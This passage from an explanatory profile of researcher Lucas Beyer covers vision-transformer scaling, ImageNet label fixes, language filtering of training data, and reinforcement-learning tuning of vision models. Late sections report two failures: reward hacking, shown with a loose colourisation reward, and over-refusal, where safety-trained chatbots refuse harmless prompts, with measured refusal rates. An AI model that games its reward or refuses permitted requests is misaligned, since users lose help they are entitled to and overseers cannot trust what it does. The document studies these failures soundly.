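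Several readers thought he had avoided the problem by treating 1,024 pixels as high resolution. One uses ConvNeXt to classify images of 4,096 by 2,048 pixels and can't shrink them without losing very fine details. At that size, a ViT with 16-pixel patches would have 32,768 tokens, and comparing pairs of tokens would take about seven times as much computation as everything else, so this reader has a good case. Another mentioned outlining objects in full-HD video at 60 frames per second, which means processing about 8,100 tokens every 17 milliseconds.

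The usual solution is to cut the picture into tiles. Splitting the 4,096 by 2,048 image into 32 tiles of 512 by 512 pixels reduces the number of pairs by a factor of 32, but information then can't pass between tiles. A reader who works with such images warned of errors along the tile borders. The reader found Beyer's article too sweeping, though it allowed for exceptions such as satellite and medical images. The same reader also said that beginners often overestimate the resolution they need.

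In the thesis *Vision Models That See 10 Billion Pixels at Once*, Shi (2026) sides with those who need detail. Shrinking a large image removes small text and distant objects, so Shi looks for designs that don't use the same amount of computation on every pixel. If that works, the choice between shrinking an image and processing all of it at full resolution becomes less important.

*Which Transformer to Favor*, a 2025 benchmark from outside the dispute, compared more than 45 image-classification models on accuracy, speed and memory under the same training conditions. The plain ViT was still among the best trade-offs on several measures, despite many later designs meant to be more efficient. A larger model was generally a better use of computation than larger images. Both results favour Beyer, but hybrids of attention and convolution did especially well on memory, which favours LeCun's design.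 Robinson's AI Engineer talk gives another reason to prefer simple parts. Hiera's designers started with a transformer that had many image-specific components and removed them step by step. The model got faster, and pretraining taught it what those components had supplied.

Beyer has a strong case against the common belief that quadratic attention makes ViTs impractical for anything beyond small images. LeCun's claim was narrower. It concerned real-time work at high resolution, and the fact that most people don't need every pixel of a video doesn't help someone who does.

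### Wrong labels and near-duplicates

All these comparisons depend on a sound test, and for years the main test in Beyer's field, ImageNet, had wrong answers in it. Some of its labels are mistaken. It also gives each photograph only one label, so if a picture of a desk shows a laptop and a mouse but is labelled "laptop", a model that answers "mouse" gets no credit.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer and his co-authors relabelled ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use to score models. They used models to generate candidate labels, which people then judged. An image can have several correct labels in the new set, called ReaL, and a model scores a point if its answer is one of them. On his homepage, Beyer describes the validation labels as "completely fixed". That is generous, because people still had to make judgement calls about what counts as present in a picture.

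The corrected labels matter most when the leading models are close together. Google's largest ViT set a record in 2021 on the original labels but not on the corrected ones, so the record is weak evidence of which model was better. Beyer's group had already begun to report results on both sets of labels. Google Research's *Transformers for Image Recognition at Scale*, which announced the first ViT, includes ReaL among its tests.

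A test can also be too easy because the model has seen nearly identical examples in training. Beyer ran into this early in his career with the QMUL dataset for estimating which way a head is turned. Its makers had split video frames at random into training and test sets. Consecutive frames look almost the same, so most test images had a near-duplicate in the training set, and a model could do well by memorizing the training images. Keeping all the frames of each video in the same set would have avoided the problem.

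That finding, he writes, "majorly marked my obsession for detecting and removing near-duplicates". In the 2021 scaling study, the team removed near-duplicates of test images before training. He drew a similar lesson from plotting the same head images with t-SNE, a popular method for mapping complicated data in two dimensions. It "always shows you pretty structure even when there really isn't", so neat clusters on the map are poor evidence of clusters in the data.

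## What has he said about AI progress and AI safety?

Beyer has written in detail about particular ways in which models fail, and much less about where AI as a whole is heading.

### Progress and scale

In May 2026 he gave a lecture at ETH Zürich, a Swiss technical university, titled "Vision in the Age of LLMs" (large language models). According to a machine-generated summary, he described training as a sequence of pretraining, mid-training (usually a stage on more carefully chosen data) and fine-tuning, and said that perception is largely solved. "Solved" could mean recognising everyday objects or seeing everything a person can see, and automatic summaries tend to drop the qualifications that would show which he meant. The summary is therefore reasonable evidence of the lecture's subject but weak evidence of how broadly he meant the claim.

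His December 2024 repost about OpenAI's o3 model is even weaker evidence of his views, because someone else wrote it. The original poster mocked the claim that "scale is done" and pointed to "huge progress" on hard benchmarks such as ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few coloured grids.

In Beyer's 2021 scaling study, more compute kept improving the models, but by less and less. That is evidence against the claim that "scale is done", at least for the models of the time, but it doesn't suggest that scale alone is enough. The study tested image classifiers, so it provides little evidence about whether a language model can reason.

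Beyer's own posts from the same weeks are mostly about his work. When he announced PaliGemma 2, he also promised "Better OCR!" (reading text in pictures) and "Less hallucination!" His Bluesky posts largely end in early 2025, before coding agents became everyday tools, so they don't show what he thinks of such agents.

### Whose pictures are in the test?

Whether perception counts as solved depends partly on where the test images come from. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of training only on images with English captions, the approach used for CLIP and Beyer's own SigLIP. They trained SigLIP models on three versions of a large web collection: one with only English captions, one with captions in all languages, and one with the same images as the second but all captions machine-translated into English. The translated version helps separate the effect of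 the images from that of the language.

Every model processed 10 billion image-caption pairs, and the team trained three models per version to see how much the scores varied by chance. These are the average scores, in per cent:

| Test | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
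| Country where a photo was taken (GeoDE) | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Finding the right caption (COCO) | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

The English-only model misidentified the Milad Tower in Iran as the CN Tower in Canada, and São Paulo's cathedral as a basilica in Montreal. The gap between it and the models trained on worldwide data was largest in guessing a photo's country. For that test, the team froze the image model and trained a simple classifier on up to 25 photos per country, so captions played no direct part. The models trained on worldwide data had evidently learned more about what different places look like.

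Dollar Street is a set of photos of household items, each labelled with the family's monthly income. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of the items from the poorest homes (up to $200 a month) and 62.4% of those from the richest. Training on translated worldwide data narrowed this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 points, so the English filter accounts for only a small part of it. Without translation, worldwide data barely changed the overall score on household items.

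On ImageNet and COCO, the English-only model did best. Most of the pictures in both come from Western countries, so a developer who chooses training data by these two scores will choose the English filter and never notice its drawbacks. A test in many languages doesn't necessarily reveal them either. Crossmodal-3600 has captions in 36 languages, but with English captions it showed no significant difference between the three kinds of model. When Pouget and colleagues looked at its pictures, they found that tourists had probably taken most of the non-Western ones. Of the 100 pictures from the Arab world, 12 show cars.

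The paper calls for an end to pretraining on English-filtered data and offers a compromise: pretrain on translated worldwide data, then fine-tune briefly on English data. When the English stage took up the last sixth of training, the model scored 70.3% on ImageNet, level with the English-only model, and 45.9% on landmarks, compared with the English-only model's 43.8%. But the English stage wiped out nearly two-thirds of the gain from worldwide data. Mixing five parts English with one part worldwide data from the start gave the same ImageNet score and a slightly better 46.4% on landmarks, but a new mixture means training a new model, which takes more than 12 times as much training as a short fine-tuning run.

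On his homepage, Beyer summarizes the lesson as "Don't filter image-text data", but the experiments are evidence only against filtering by language. The team had already removed sensitive and personal information from all three versions of the data. When it repeated the comparison after a quality filter had removed about 60% of the pairs, worldwide data still had an advantage on landmarks and household objects. Pouget and colleagues also say that they have no precise definition of cultural diversity and mainly compare countries, regions and income groups.

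### Misalignment as a gap between training and use

A model can also fail its users because training rewarded the wrong thing. *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* (Pinto, Kolesnikov et al., 2023), on which Beyer is the fourth of five authors, uses "misalignment" to mean a gap between a model's predictions and their intended use. This meaning is much narrower than the one used in debates about AI systems that pursue their own goals.

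Their main example is object detection, where a model has to draw a box around each object and name it. They first trained a model to imitate boxes drawn by people. Imitation teaches a model which outputs are likely, but not which mistakes matter to the user. Designers of earlier detectors had worked around this with tricks. Pix2seq, for example, added fake boxes to the training data so that the model would output more boxes.

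Pinto and colleagues instead continued training with RL, using a score for the whole set of boxes. The aim is to raise the average reward $R(x,y)$ over the outputs $y$ that the model produces for a picture $x$. The reward for a given output is fixed, and only the output's probability depends on the parameters $\theta$. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, the direction of improvement is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

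The gradient on the right applies only to the model's own probabilities, so the reward can come from any program or a person, as long as it is a number.

As usual in RL, the size of each update depends on the score minus a baseline. For each picture, the team drew two outputs from the model and used the second one's score as the baseline for the first. One of their rewards is the number of real objects found, minus 0.3 for each duplicate box. Suppose a photo shows five chairs. The first output finds four but boxes one of them twice, scoring 3.7, and the second finds three, scoring 3. The difference is 0.7, so the update makes the first output more likely. If the first output had found only two chairs, the difference would be −1 and the update would make it less likely. Without the baseline, the update would make any output with a positive score more likely, even a poor one. Because the second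 output is drawn independently of the first, subtracting its score reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average direction.

With this reward, average recall (the share of real objects the model finds) rose from 54.4% to 68.4% on COCO. A second version aimed at mean average precision, which also penalises false boxes according to the model's confidence in them. That score rose from 39.2% to 54.3%, while Pix2seq had reached 47.1% with a network of the same size and 50.0% with a larger one. The second gain isn't due to RL alone, because the team used ordinary supervised training to teach the model how confident to be.

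An experiment with image captions helps to explain why such a short extra stage can achieve so much. The imitation model already wrote excellent captions occasionally, but they weren't the ones it rated most probable. Even the most probable of 10,000 captions scored well below what the tuned model typically wrote. RL made these rare good outputs common.

The method depends entirely on the reward, and some of the paper's own rewards have obvious flaws. The recall reward does not penalize a box around a bare patch of wall, so it encourages a model to keep guessing until it reaches the maximum number of boxes. That may be fine for a search tool, where a missed object is worse than a false alarm, but not for a robot that brakes for each box.

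The reward for colouring black-and-white photos is even looser. It multiplies the share of vividly coloured pixels by a measure of how varied the hues are. After 1,000 training steps, the share of vivid pixels had risen from 46% to 97%, and the pictures in the paper look livelier. But the reward doesn't measure whether the colours are right, so an elephant in patches of pink and green would score very well and one in correct grey would score close to zero.

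Pinto and colleagues warn of this problem, known as reward hacking, in which a model may "exploit weaknesses in the reward definition". They checked whether their rewards for detection and segmentation (outlining everything in a picture) rose together with the official benchmark scores, and found no significant divergence. This check can't show whether the benchmark itself is a poor measure of what users need. They suggest that later work could use human feedback, or tune a robot's vision for the probability that the robot grasps an object successfully, which would be much closer to the real goal.

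Beyer describes this work as "concurrent to RLHF in NLP", meaning reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models. This slightly overstates how early the work was, because the paper cites research from 2020 and 2022 that had already trained language models this way, and presents its contribution as bringing the approach to vision.

### How refusals spread to harmless questions

Safety training for chatbots can leave a similar gap between what the training data reward and what the developers want. Beyer wrote about this kind of training in an early 2025 note responding to DeepSeek's refusals to answer questions about Xi Jinping.

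Such training can affect more answers than intended because the examples often fit more than one rule. For example, a training set might have 1,000 hostile questions about a politician, each paired with a refusal, and 9,000 questions about other subjects, each paired with a helpful answer. A model could learn to refuse hostile questions about him, or to refuse whenever his name appears. Both rules fit all 10,000 examples, so the training data don't favor the first, and a name is much easier to detect than hostility. The difference only shows when somebody asks a harmless question about him, such as whether he exists.

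Adding harmless questions about the same politician, with ordinary answers, to the fine-tuning data would distinguish the two rules. Fine-tuning penalises the model by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the desired answer. On one of the new questions, a model that relies on the name might give the ordinary answer a probability of 1%, for a penalty of 4.6, while a model that had learned the intended rule might give it 99%, for a penalty of 0.01. Training would therefore strongly discourage relying on the name.

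Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, measured how large the effect can be. They trained three language models to refuse harmful requests, then tested them on 250 harmless prompts written to look dangerous. The models refused this share of them:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 0.4% | 17.2% |
| Example answers | 59.6% | 36.0% | 62.4% |
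| Example answers with reasoning | 42.8% | 0.8% | 24.0% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 34.4% | 31.6% | 32.0% |

For the two methods that use example answers, four-fifths of the training prompts were harmless, but that didn't prevent the problem. The harmless prompts came from a general collection of instructions, so probably few resembled dangerous requests closely enough to rule out a shortcut. Reasoning about why a request is safe or harmful helped all three models, Gemma most of all. Gemma also gave in to fewer harmful requests than the version trained on plain answers, so it didn't improve simply by refusing less. The test prompts are deliberately difficult, so the percentages don't measure how often these models would refuse everyday questions. Nguyen and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can misjudge some answers.

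DeepSeek's refusals may have another cause. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* describes two likely forms of censorship in chatbots registered with China's internet regulator: training the model to follow "core socialist values", and keyword filtering. A filter can block a question regardless of what the model has learned. And a company trying to avoid trouble with the regulator may be happy with a model that refuses every question about Xi, in which case the training worked as intended. Running the model's published weights without the company's filters would show whether the refusal comes from the model, but not whether the company wanted it to be so broad.

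### AI risk and regulation

We found no statements by Beyer on catastrophic risk from AI, regulation, pausing AI development, or whether companies should publish the weights of their most capable models. He may well have commented on some of these on X.

Beyer's career is not good evidence of his views on AI safety. On his homepage he describes his job at OpenAI as "Fundamental Research towards AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can), but that doesn't show how dangerous he thinks AGI is or who he thinks should oversee it. He also lists "open-sourcing" SigLIP among his achievements. He was evidently glad to release that model, but someone can favour publishing an image-caption model and still oppose publishing a system that could help with cyberattacks.
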